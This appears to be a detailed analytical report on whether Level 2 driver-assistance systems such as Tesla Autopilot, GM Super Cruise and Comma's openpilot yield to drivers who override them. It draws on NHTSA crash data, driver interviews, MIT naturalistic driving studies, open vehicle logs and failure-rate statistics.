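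NHTSA's label for those five crashes is more informative. It classed them as overrides that cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on. With the new setting on, an override should have cancelled both. If the agency applied its label literally, the setting was off in all five cars, and the crashes are evidence against making it optional, but they do not show whether it works when on. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of cars with the setting on and off, along with any tests of the design on human drivers.

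By October 2024, Tesla had counted 1,982,431 cars as remedied, or 97.6% of the total, according to recall figures from NHTSA (2025). That figure measures how many cars received the update, so a recall could in principle reach 100% even if the option were switched off in every car.

None of the five parts reduces the resistance that NHTSA's testers felt at the wheel. The agency's letter mentions other updates Tesla made outside the recall, but the known ones dealt with skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn-only lanes. Owners who installed the recall update therefore had no reason to expect the wheel to turn more easily. Tesla could have changed the steering in a later update without announcing it, and only a new test with a torque sensor would show that.

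### Owner complaints and company reports

Owner complaints played a small part in the investigation. Anyone can send NHTSA a complaint about a safety problem, and its staff read each one. NHTSA says that only 12 of the 467 crashes that informed the conclusions had such a complaint, though it verified that Autopilot had been engaged in all 12.

Complaints are more useful for detecting faults that startle people. In another investigation, owners told both NHTSA and Tesla that their cars had braked suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in the lane, and NHTSA noted that the two sets of complaints described the same conditions. It closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this did not mean there was no defect. Resistance at the wheel is harder to report. Many owners would mistake it for the car's normal steering, and an owner who writes that the wheel resisted could be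 describing lane centring, an emergency lane-keeping function or a failing power-steering motor. Written complaints rarely include enough detail to tell which. They also do not come with a count of miles driven or of overrides that went smoothly, so a hundred complaints could reflect a common fault or simply a large number of cars on the road.

Most of the later crashes in EA22-002 were reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, companies must also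 report a crash within five days if a vehicle was towed away, and must report less serious crashes monthly.

The order applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Without such a window, most crashes involving inadvertent overrides would be missing from the data. In the phone example, the override had turned Autosteer off by the time the car left the road. Only the cruise control was still running, so the car was at Level 1 at the moment of impact, and a rule that covered only that moment would exclude the crash. The 30-second rule includes it, as it would a crash in which the system switched itself off just before impact. NHTSA also counts failed attempts to engage a system within that period.

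The window can also include crashes unrelated to the system. At 65 mph a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds. A driver could brake to cancel the system, leave the motorway and hit another car at the end of the slip road, all within that time. An entry therefore shows that the system was in use shortly before the crash, but someone still has to work out whether it contributed.

Companies need not report some other crashes, such as one in which a car drifts into a ditch after an override and needs a tow, but no airbag goes off and nobody goes to hospital. They may also never hear of such a crash. Tesla mostly receives data automatically when a crash sets off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag going off. Most of the other carmakers NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to report crashes. According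 to CBT News, Tesla told regulators during a later investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility that limits in its data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

A ranking of makers by number of reports would therefore partly reflect differences in their telemetry. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns against treating the reports as representative and notes that companies need not supply mileage or the number of cars they have sold. Companies can also ask to keep a report's narrative confidential, which hinders the study of overrides because the narrative would describe what the driver did and how the car responded.

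### Comma's openpilot

A more recent investigation concerns openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software. It runs on a $999 device, sold by the San Diego company Comma, that drivers mount on the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. On some car models openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only centres the car in its lane and the factory cruise control controls speed, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in a Chinese motor-industry publication.

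NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026, covering an estimated 30,000 devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the five cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four crashes injured 11 others. The agency said that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead, and it had confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes.

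In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

These allegations are about detecting obstacles, not about whether openpilot gives way to its driver. If the drivers didn't react, it may never be possible to tell from the crash reports whether it does. Comma's published rules, as quoted by IT之家, address the question more directly. They require that the driver always be able to take back control at once by pressing either pedal or the cancel button. Under Comma's rule, unlike Tesla's, pressing the accelerator should return control of both steering and speed to the driver.

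Comma doesn't list turning the wheel among the actions that disengage openpilot, so a driver who only steers shouldn't assume that it has switched off. On many car models, the code lowers the maximum steering command as the driver pushes harder against it, which is a form of shared control. Readers can use the code to calculate how much of the system's command remains at a given driver torque, a figure missing from NHTSA's published work on Autopilot. The code also shows that openpilot has offered a setting that determines whether the accelerator disengages it, so the "either pedal" rule may not hold in every owner's car.

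Comma says it limits how hard openpilot can brake, so the driver has to do most of the braking in a sudden emergency. That makes openpilot's response to the brake pedal especially important in the kind of crash NHTSA is investigating. An engineer could test this response on a bench by feeding the software a brake signal and timing how long it keeps sending commands.

The engineer would need the version of openpilot that was on the Louisiana car's device, though, and investigators would have to recover it along with its settings. Developers of a modified version can change the override rules, so a test of Comma's official release would not show how that car would have responded to its driver. Investigators would also have to show that openpilot was in control at the time, because a device can be powered on without controlling the car, as 汽车商业评论 points out. The bench test would measure only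 commands, and the force at the driver's hands also depends on the Toyota's steering motor, whose software is not public.

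## Interviews and surveys of drivers

Logs and crash files rarely show why a driver took over, and they leave out most overrides that ended safely. Drivers can report both. They can also describe how the wheel felt, but a description such as "it pulled hard" can't be converted into a torque in newton-metres.

### Why Tesla drivers disengage

The main source is a set of 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version that preceded Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Sina Nordhoff and Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology analysed what these drivers said about disengaging. Nordhoff revised the analysis and added counts in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024).

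Nordhoff found the drivers through Tesla owners' forums and on social media such as Reddit, Discord and YouTube, and some drivers referred others. They were 91% male and 42 years old on average, and 30% were engineers. 82% used both Autopilot and the Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot. Tesla had chosen who could use the Beta partly by their safety scores, so the sample probably under-represents careless drivers.

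The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. One question was whether and why drivers disengage each system, and another was whether and when the system disengages itself. Drivers read the questions on their own screens so that the interviewer's tone would influence them less.

Nordhoff sorted the answers by starting from an existing list of causes of disengagement, adding reasons that came up repeatedly, and dropping any that fewer than five drivers had raised. This left 35 reasons in five groups: the driver's own state, the driver's view of the automation, other people's reactions, the automation's monitoring of the driver, and conditions the automation can't handle. The table shows a selection.

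| Reason | What drivers described | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and events | Steering around potholes, parked cars or pedestrians | 149 |
| Expected failure | Taking over before the car could finish a manoeuvre | 138 |
| Passengers' discomfort | Family members alarmed by jerky driving or by the warnings | 28 |
| Harsh braking | Sudden braking with nothing ahead | 25 |
| Erratic steering | The wheel jerking back and forth, or the car swerving | 18 |
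| Steering towards other traffic | The car veering at a vehicle alongside | 11 |
| Accidental torque | Cancelling the system with too firm a nudge | 10 |
| Unfamiliar roads | Not trusting the system where the driver hadn't tried it | 2 |

The reasons drivers gave for disengaging are more useful than the counts. A program counted a mention whenever a word for the reason appeared within ten words of a word for disengaging, so it missed drivers who phrased it differently. It counted only two mentions of embarrassment, for example, although the 2023 version quotes five drivers on it. The highest count, 186, is for a miscellaneous group of turning manoeuvres, and may be inflated because people also talk about "turning" the system off.

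"Disengagement" also covers more than overriding here. One driver quoted under the heading of fatigue had left the Beta off for a whole trip. Nordhoff treats harsh braking as the automation disengaging itself. A driver quoted under that heading said the car slowed from 80 to 40 mph almost instantly in perfect weather, nearly causing a rear-end collision. The driver then stopped using the system for about a month, but did not describe trying to override it.

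### Accounts of resistance

A few drivers described the forces at the wheel. One said that near junctions the Beta turns the wheel back and forth with a lot of force, but that "you can stop it instantly". Another had one hand on the wheel and an elbow on the armrest when the car swerved so hard that it bent the driver's wrist and pulled the arm off the armrest. A third said the Beta was very easy to take over from because it disengages if it jerks the wheel while the driver's hands are on it.

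These accounts are compatible if the system uses a torque threshold. When the motor turns the wheel against a firm grip, the sensor reads much the same torque as when the driver turns the wheel, so the system disengages. A loose hand moves with the wheel and produces little torque. A driver with a relaxed grip could therefore be dragged along by a car that would have yielded at once to a firmer one. (One driver had worked out a defence, which was to hold the lower part of the wheel, where a spoke would meet the hand sooner.)

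The best account of a car repeating a maneuver after its driver corrected it comes from North Carolina. On an empty two-lane carriageway, the Beta moved into the left lane twice, and the driver corrected it each time. When it began to move left a third time, with another car now alongside, the driver switched it off. The Beta looks like it failed to retain the corrections, but the driver didn't say how he or she made them. Steering should have disengaged the Beta, so the driver would have had to switch it back on each time. Using the turn signal would have left it running and able to move left again.

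Drivers were clearer about the accelerator. Several pressed it to speed a hesitant car through a junction or roundabout, and one distinguished this from "taking over the driving". Reports of the Katy crash omitted this distinction.

None of the 35 reasons is that the car resisted an override. A reason was listed only if at least five drivers gave it, so resistance was probably not a common complaint among these 103 people. But neither question asked about resistance, and a driver who had to pull hard to override the car might well have mentioned only why they wanted to override it.

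*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Paula and colleagues that 78% of drivers were unable to override phantom braking, which is braking for an obstacle that isn't there. The figure alone doesn't show whether the car kept braking when the driver pressed the accelerator, which would be a failure to yield, or whether the braking ended before the driver could react, which would not.

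### Meaningful human control

The Delft group later reread the interviews using the philosophical concept of meaningful human control. The concept began in debates about autonomous weapons, as the idea that people must keep enough control over a machine to remain responsible for what it does. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans, such as a driver's wish to change lanes smoothly. Tracing requires that responsibility for the outcome lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

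Roughly, tracking determines how often a driver needs to override the car, and yielding determines what happens when the driver does. For example, a car tracks the driver's reasons if it steers around a pothole as the driver would have, without any override. If it heads straight for the pothole but gives way at the driver's touch, it has yielded perfectly but failed to track those reasons.

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tracking was associated with feeling safe and trusting the car. A program searched 99 of the interviews for passages in which a word for accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping lane appeared within about 20 words of a word for safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Their results, added up over the four tasks, are as follows.

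| The driver | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Tracking and feeling matched closely, but partly because the researchers judged both from the same few sentences. A driver who complains that the car braked too late is reporting both a failure and a bad feeling.

In the 15 cases where drivers felt safe or trusted the car despite a failure, some of the explanations concerned overriding. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking, and said this was why they felt very safe. Another braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and had never felt unsafe. Others assumed that the car's decisions were better than their own, including a driver who saw it move into a lane that turned out to be faster ten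 seconds later. In the one opposite case, a driver thought Autopilot might brake faster than a human but still felt obliged to rely on their own judgment.

Drivers may tolerate a good deal of bad driving from a car that is easy to override. This is reassuring as long as they are right to be confident that they can take over. The driver with a foot on the accelerator has presumably tested that override many times. Someone who has only overridden the car gently, on a quiet road, may feel just as safe without knowing how it responds in an emergency.

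The 2025 paper covers both conditions. For tracking, Suryana and colleagues compared drivers' accounts of four safety features with Tesla's descriptions of them, and noted whether the drivers felt safe. Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance worked as described and felt safe to drivers in more than 80% of mentions. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings did so less consistently, and drivers complained of phantom braking and missed debris. Drivers never felt positive about a feature that had not worked as Tesla described.

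To assess tracing, the 2025 paper examined whether drivers knew the rules, could take corrective action and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned keeping one hand on it. Nineteen explicitly accepted responsibility for the car. Many were more ready to intervene with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found the same contrast in these interviews, and that some Autopilot users hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. The 2025 paper concludes that the two systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control.

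That conclusion is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about whether the cars yield. The test of corrective action relied on drivers' answers about their own readiness, and a driver can be ready to correct a car that doesn't accept the correction. One relevant remark came from a driver who normally steers on the highway with one hand on top of the wheel, making small corrections, and found that this "doesn't work very well with Autopilot".

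*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) proposes that operators will feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The contrast between the Beta and Autopilot fits this proposal, but it hardly shows that perceived hazard is the only way to make drivers feel responsible. One alternative is to let them keep steering.

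### Whether cooperative steering changes drivers' intentions

A system has cooperative steering if its lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller and colleagues used their survey of 1,260 owners to examine whether owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which have cooperative steering, are more willing to steer than owners of Tesla and GM systems, which switch lane centring off when the driver steers.

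The owners came from an online panel. To take part, each had to find the set speed, the vehicle ahead and the steering indicator in a picture of the dashboard, and 1,491 people failed. The rest watched three motorway videos filmed from a car of their own make, with the system on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer veered in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

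After adjusting for what people would do without the system, owners of cooperative systems were more likely to say they would steer to one side, by 36% on the clear road, 26% with the steady trailer and 29% with the weaving one. In the two trailer scenarios, they were also 40% and 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, after adjusting for how often they usually drove hands-free. On the clear road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands off.

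IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) quotes Mueller calling the differences in hands-free driving "sizable", which they are in relative terms. The table gives the raw percentages for the weaving trailer.

| Owners | Lane centring when the driver steers | Would steer to one side, system off | Would steer to one side, system on | No hands on the wheel, system on |
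|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Switches off | 48% | 33% | 9% |
| GM | Switches off | 45% | 33% | 11% |
| Ford | Stays on | 43% | 44% | 7% |
| Nissan | Stays on | 54% | 41% | 3% |

About 10% of Tesla and GM owners would keep their hands off the wheel, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. Most owners in every group would keep both hands on the wheel.

The steering figures also give reason to doubt that cooperative steering is the cause. Among Tesla, GM and Nissan owners, the share who would steer to one side is 12 to 15 percentage points lower with the system on than with it off, while among Ford owners it is about the same. The pattern for the steady trailer is similar. If cooperative steering kept people steering, Nissan owners should resemble Ford owners here, but they don't. The comparison is rough, because only the system-off question let people stay behind the pickup. Still,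 with only two makers in each group, a survey can't easily separate the effect of steering design from other differences between the makers' owners.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that people choose their cars, but they controlled for habitual hands-free use and for what each person would do without the system. Each group also contains one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. These are good answers to the obvious objections, but unmeasured differences between brands remain. An earlier survey, reported in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, has the same weakness. Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were more likely than users of Nissan's ProPILOT to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Only ProPILOT stayed on when the driver steered, so the survey can't separate the effect of that feature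 from other differences between the brands.

Mueller suggests that drivers hesitate to steer if they will have to reactivate the system repeatedly. This is plausible, but most Tesla and GM owners in the survey believed that their systems stayed on. IIHS describes the influence as implicit, meaning that it affects drivers whatever they think their system does. This could be true, since people do form habits around machines they misunderstand, but testing it would require watching people drive.

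In the survey's two trailer scenarios, 30% to 41% of owners in each group said they would press the accelerator to get past, while 4% to 13% said they would brake and stay behind. This suggests that on a difficult stretch of road, many drivers would choose the override that leaves lane centring on or only pauses it. Mueller and colleagues did not measure how hard each system resists the driver's hands, so the systems they class as cooperative may feel quite different to the driver.

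### How far to trust drivers' accounts

Mueller's survey is a rare case in which drivers' self-reports can be checked, because IIHS had tested on a track how each system responds to steering. Most Tesla and GM owners were wrong about how their own cars respond, so an owner's statement that the car kept steering while the driver steered is weak evidence that it did.

Drivers also confuse one feature with another. A sudden stop feels much the same to the driver whether cruise control or automatic emergency braking caused it, and the driver whose car slowed to 40 mph used both "automatic emergency brake" and "phantom braking" for the same event. Researchers can confuse features too. Several remarks that Suryana and colleagues classified under lane departure avoidance, an emergency function, plainly describe Autopilot's ordinary lane centring on long trips. The researchers concede that they didn't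 ask drivers what level of automation their cars had, but argue that drivers understand automation through its behaviour and their own duties, that the answers showed a general grasp of the limits, and that Tesla explains those limits. These points reasonably support the claim that drivers knew they had to supervise, but they don't help identify which feature acted.

Drivers remember dramatic events better than routine ones, so an owner who has forgotten a hundred smooth overrides will remember the one that hurt a wrist. One interviewee avoided this problem by showing the researcher videos of several of the events. Interviewers would learn much more about how systems yield to drivers if they routinely requested such videos and asked which control the driver used and what the wheel did next. The regulator's staff usually can't ask these questions of owners who submit complaints.

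The Tesla drivers were also enthusiasts, and *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* calls them early adopters. The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Enthusiasts may put up with a car that other people would return, but several of these drivers repeated the same test route after each update to look for failures. They also described software from before February 2023, when the first paper from the interviews appeared, so their accounts of erratic steering may not apply to current versions.

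None of this gives a rate, such as interventions per mile. One driver had never gone more than about a kilometre on the Beta without intervening, while another doubted it could run for ten minutes. Twenty-five mentions of harsh braking could come from a thousand miles of driving or a million. More interviews wouldn't solve this, because few people know how many miles they have driven with a system on, let alone how many times they overrode it. Nordhoff and de Winter recommend studying a representative group of drivers in everyday traffic, where instruments in the car can record both.

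## The MIT study of everyday driving

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit a car with cameras and a data logger, then leave it with an ordinary driver for weeks, months or years. The driver decides where to go and when to switch the assistance on. Because the logger runs on every trip, the data include overrides that the driver forgets and overrides that ended safely, which crash investigators never see. This avoids the selection effect in crash files.

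*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a large study of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By late 2017 it had covered 511,638 miles with 122 drivers in 29 cars. Twenty-three of the cars were Teslas, and two were Cadillac CT6s with Super Cruise, which works hands-free on mapped motorways.

### Recording a drive

Some participants let MIT fit the equipment in their own cars for more than a year. Others borrowed an MIT car for about a month and commuted in it, after passing checks of their criminal and driving records and taking a training session. Every driver signed a consent form that an ethics board had approved, and labels on the windows of participants' own cars warned anyone else who got in. The researchers deleted trips by people who had not consented, and any trip that a participant asked them to remove. (An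 alarming trip could therefore disappear from the data.)

The logger sits in the boot. Three or four cameras film the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead, and sometimes the instrument display. The logger reads messages from the Controller Area Network (CAN), which the car's computers use to exchange data about speed, pedals, steering and the state of the driver-assistance system. It cannot transmit on the network, so it can't disturb the system under study.

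Each CAN message consists of an identifying number and a few bytes of data, and carmakers publish little about what either means. The MIT team therefore stores all the messages and decodes what it can later. The camera on the instrument display supplies some of the information missing from the network data. Software then matches each video frame, recorded at 30 frames a second, with the value of every decoded message nearest in time. The resulting resolution of about 33 milliseconds is fine enough to time a delay of 0.3 seconds if the data include the right signals.

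*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, describes how transfers of control are found. A program first scans the CAN data and flags possible disengagements. Trained coders then watch the video from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after each one, confirm that it happened, and note the circumstances. For finer measures, they mark frame by frame where the driver is looking and how many hands are on the wheel.

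### Who ends a spell of automated driving

The group's best-known result comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 paper that covers 18,928 Autopilot disengagements by drivers who used the system for 34.8% of their miles. Slashdot's *MIT Study* gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, so the drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, with one disengagement about every six miles.

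Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024) break down the number in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute report.

| What ended the spell | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver braked, steered or used the Autopilot stalk | 18,800 | 99.3% |
| Car told the driver to take over immediately | 115 | 0.6% |
| Car's alert to put hands on the wheel | 13 | 0.1% |
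| Total | 18,928 | 100% |

Their report prints the total as 18,938, but its parts add up to the figure in the MIT paper. *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018) reported a similar result from an earlier count, in which the car started 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements in a study of 34 volunteers and 22 cars. Human drivers also start most disengagements in test fleets of automated vehicles. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (HASS COE, 2024) analysed Californian reports for 2022 and 2023, in which human drivers started 86% of disengagements on average.

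Perez and colleagues do not split the 18,800 by which control the driver used, which limits their use here. Pressing the brake or turning the wheel tests whether the system yields to that input, while using the stalk is closer to pressing an off switch.

Pnina Gershon and colleagues studied Super Cruise in *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving* (2021). Drivers used the system for a quarter of about 22,000 miles, and control passed between driver and system nearly ten times per trip. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, calls these transfers interventions and reports that drivers made them because they preferred to drive, not in response to danger. Gershon had expected people to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the motorway, but found "a high degree of collaboration". Not every transfer of control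 is an override, so there may have been fewer than ten overrides per trip.

The share of disengagements that drivers started can be estimated by combining two results. Perez and colleagues found that the average spell of Super Cruise lasted 2.8 minutes, or 2.8 miles at an assumed 60 mph. In their later paper, Gershon and colleagues found 265 disengagements that the car started over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on. That distance would contain about 1,970 spells, of which the car ended 13% and drivers the other 87%. The car started a much larger share of disengagements with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, probably in part because Super Cruise hands back the steering when it reaches the limits of the roads and conditions it was designed for.

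The label "started by the car" covers some takeover requests that the driver prompted. Gershon and colleagues include cases in which the car issued a request because the driver had accelerated beyond what the cruise control had the authority to brake for.

### What drivers were doing when they took over

The MIT coders reviewed the moments around the Autopilot disengagements for "tricky situations", meaning events that could have led to damage, injury or death if the driver had paid no attention. They found 8,729 and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. This result measures drivers' vigilance, because the coders would have used the same label if the car had then resisted the driver.

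Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) come closer to studying the car's behaviour in *Takeover Context Matters*. They took 525 Autopilot takeovers and 214 Super Cruise takeovers from the MIT data, with eight male drivers for each system, and grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the next 10 seconds.

| Movement after the takeover | Autopilot: takeovers, mean speed | Super Cruise: takeovers, mean speed |
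|---|---|---|
| Little change in speed or direction | 324, 63 mph | 143, 63 mph |
| Strong braking | 119, 52 mph | 52, 58 mph |
| Strong acceleration from low speed | 42, 26 mph | 12, 24 mph |
| Evasive manoeuvre at low speed | 25, 18 mph | 7, 12 mph |
| Swerve to the right at low speed | 14, 14 mph | None |

(The Autopilot groups add up to 524.) Most takeovers were uneventful. Drivers who braked at motorway speed were often approaching an exit or slow traffic, and half of the Autopilot drivers in that group reached an exit or minor road within a minute. Yang and colleagues attribute the more abrupt takeovers at low speeds behind another car to hard braking in the Cadillacs and large steering movements in the Teslas.

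These measurements are some evidence that the systems yielded to the driver. In the right-swerve group, the steering wheel reached an average of about 60 degrees to the right, so the system can't have been holding it in place by then. In the Super Cruise braking group, the cars slowed at up to 4.9 metres per second squared on average, so any remaining command to keep up speed was too weak to prevent the braking. But Yang and colleagues measured angles and movement, not torque, so we can't tell whether drivers turned the wheel lightly or had to wrench it.

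Naturalistic video is better suited to studying clarity. After the car initiated a Super Cruise disengagement, the share of glances at the instrument display rose from 8% to 27%. Gershon and colleagues suggest that drivers were looking for the reason or checking the system's state. Checking made sense because in 89% of cases the car handed back only the steering and left cruise control on. Comparing these glances with those after a driver's own override would show whether drivers are equally unsure when they cause the change themselves.

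### Why failed overrides are missing from the count

A list of disengagements includes only cases in which the system switched off, so it omits cases in which the driver tried to override the system but it resisted and stayed on.

Suppose a driver pulls the wheel to the left for a second, feels it push back, and gives up. Autopilot's status stays "on" throughout, so a search for status changes misses the attempt. If the driver then brakes, the search finds one disengagement that appears to have gone smoothly. The 18,800 disengagements therefore include only the times drivers acted and Autopilot then switched off, so they can't be used to count the times it stayed on despite a driver's action. They also leave out drivers who only pressed the accelerator, which doesn't switch Autopilot off.

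The Virginia Tech study has a similar gap because its search for overrides also began with deactivations. Perez and colleagues analysed 20,043 spells of Level 2 driving in 47 Subarus. They assumed that a driver had overridden the system if the car's data showed acceleration, or more than 3.5 degrees of steering, in the two seconds before the system went off. Most of the overrides involved the pedals, and the few that involved steering were probably lane changes without a turn signal. Lane centring can turn the wheel by a few degrees in a bend, so the steering rule can misclassify the system's input as the driver's.

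Both studies also exclude most brief overrides. Perez and colleagues merged spells less than five seconds apart, and Yang and colleagues kept only takeovers followed by at least 10 seconds of manual driving. If a driver steered around a pothole and let the system resume after three seconds, neither study would count the override. These rules are sensible for studying how people use automation, but they remove the cases that would show whether a system stays withdrawn for long enough.

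To find failed overrides, a researcher would have to search for the driver's input first and then check how the system responded. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, had 120 drivers each use one of ten cars for four weeks, but the takeover analysis of that data started with 449 takeover requests from the steering features rather than with driver input.

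### Signals that would show yielding

A search that starts from the driver's input needs several signals on one clock.

| Signal | What it would establish | Usual availability |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's torque on the wheel | When the driver acted, and how hard | On the network in many cars, but undocumented |
| Torque that the system requests from the steering motor | Whether the system let go, how fast and how completely | Often undocumented, or out of the logger's reach |
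| System state | Whether assistance was on, suspended or off | Often decodable, or visible on the instrument display |
| Pedal positions and the system's speed command | The same for speed control | Pedals often decodable, the command less often |
| Time stamps | The delay between input and response | Supplied by the logger |

The system's own torque request is the most important of these and the hardest to get. As in the Katy crash, a record of the wheel's angle can't replace it. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) analyses about 97 hours of driving by two MIT participants and concludes that even small rotations of the steering wheel cause Autopilot to disengage. But if the motor is holding the wheel still, a driver may have to pull quite hard to turn it by two degrees, so this finding doesn't show that the system yields to a light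 touch.

Access to data varies even within one study. Yang and colleagues had the wheel's rotation speed only for the Cadillacs and sideways acceleration only for the Teslas. Perez and colleagues could read the state of the automation from the network in just 47 of the Virginia Tech fleet's 249 cars. For the others, they tried using software to read the instrument display on video, but this did not produce usable data in time.

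### Open vehicle logs

Since 2025, outsiders have been able to examine some of these signals. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) provides 389.1 hours of CAN data and video from 62 car models. About 323 hours come from three experienced drivers testing 19 rented models in Florida, and the rest from users of Comma's openpilot devices. In the rented cars, the device only recorded data, leaving the factory system in control. Its detailed logs contain a reading every 10 milliseconds.

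The team had to reverse-engineer much of the data. They started from public files that translate CAN messages for some makes, adapted files from similar models, and checked candidate signals by watching what the car did. According to an earlier version of the dataset, also called *OpenLKA* (2025), the variables differ between models for this reason. The later version includes a table of available signals, which shows steering data for all six makes listed and marks Tesla's as reverse-engineered. The table has a single column for steering, so a user would have to open the files to find out whether a given model records the driver's torque and the motor's torque separately.

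Existing work with the data concentrates on how well the cars steer. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025), for example, evaluates their position in the lane. The test drivers kept the assistance on whenever they could, unless it disengaged or let the car stray badly. This protocol suits research on lane keeping but is poor for collecting overrides. The community drives may be more useful for that purpose because they mix assisted and manual driving.

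No published analysis of OpenLKA yet appears to plot the driver's torque against the lane centring's response, but this should be feasible for car models with both signals. An analyst would find every moment when lane centring was on and the driver's torque passed, say, 1 Nm, then plot the system's torque over the next two seconds. A fall towards zero would show yielding, and a rise in the opposite direction would show resistance. For shared-control systems, the analyst would have to decide beforehand how much remaining torque counts as a failure. The same plot would show how much force each override took, how quickly the system yielded and how completely, all in traffic and with drivers who weren't thinking about a test.

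### How rare a failure can be ruled out

If a researcher did carry out such a search and found no failures, the system could still have a small failure rate. How high that rate could plausibly be depends on the number of overrides examined.

If the true failure rate is p and the overrides are independent, the probability of seeing n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

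(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. The approximation is good for large n but useless for very small n. For example, it gives a bound of 100% after three trials.

| Overrides with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 19,000 | 0.016% |

If three clean runs in a track test are the only evidence, the system could thus still fail more often than it works. A tester who also knows that the software behaves the same way each time has more evidence. With 19,000 clean overrides, the failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 1 in 6,300.

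Even a failure rate of 1 in 6,300 disengagements could mean many failures across a large fleet. At the MIT drivers' rate of about one disengagement every six miles, it amounts to one failure in roughly 38,000 miles on Autopilot. If two million cars each covered 3,000 miles a year with the system on (an invented figure), there would be about 160,000 failures a year. Most would presumably end with the driver pulling harder or braking.

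A dataset the size of the MIT study's could support the 0.016% bound if a researcher searched it properly. The study itself does not establish the bound, because nobody checked the 18,800 driver-initiated disengagements for resistance, and the list would have left out many failures anyway. A search that caught only half of the failures would double the bound to about 0.032%.

### Volunteers, old software and few emergencies

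The formula is valid only if the overrides are independent draws from the situations that matter, and 19,000 overrides by a few dozen people in about 22 cars are not. If resistance came from a fault in particular cars, such as a badly calibrated torque sensor, the relevant sample would be the 22 cars. With none of them faulty, the upper bound on the share of faulty cars would be 13%.

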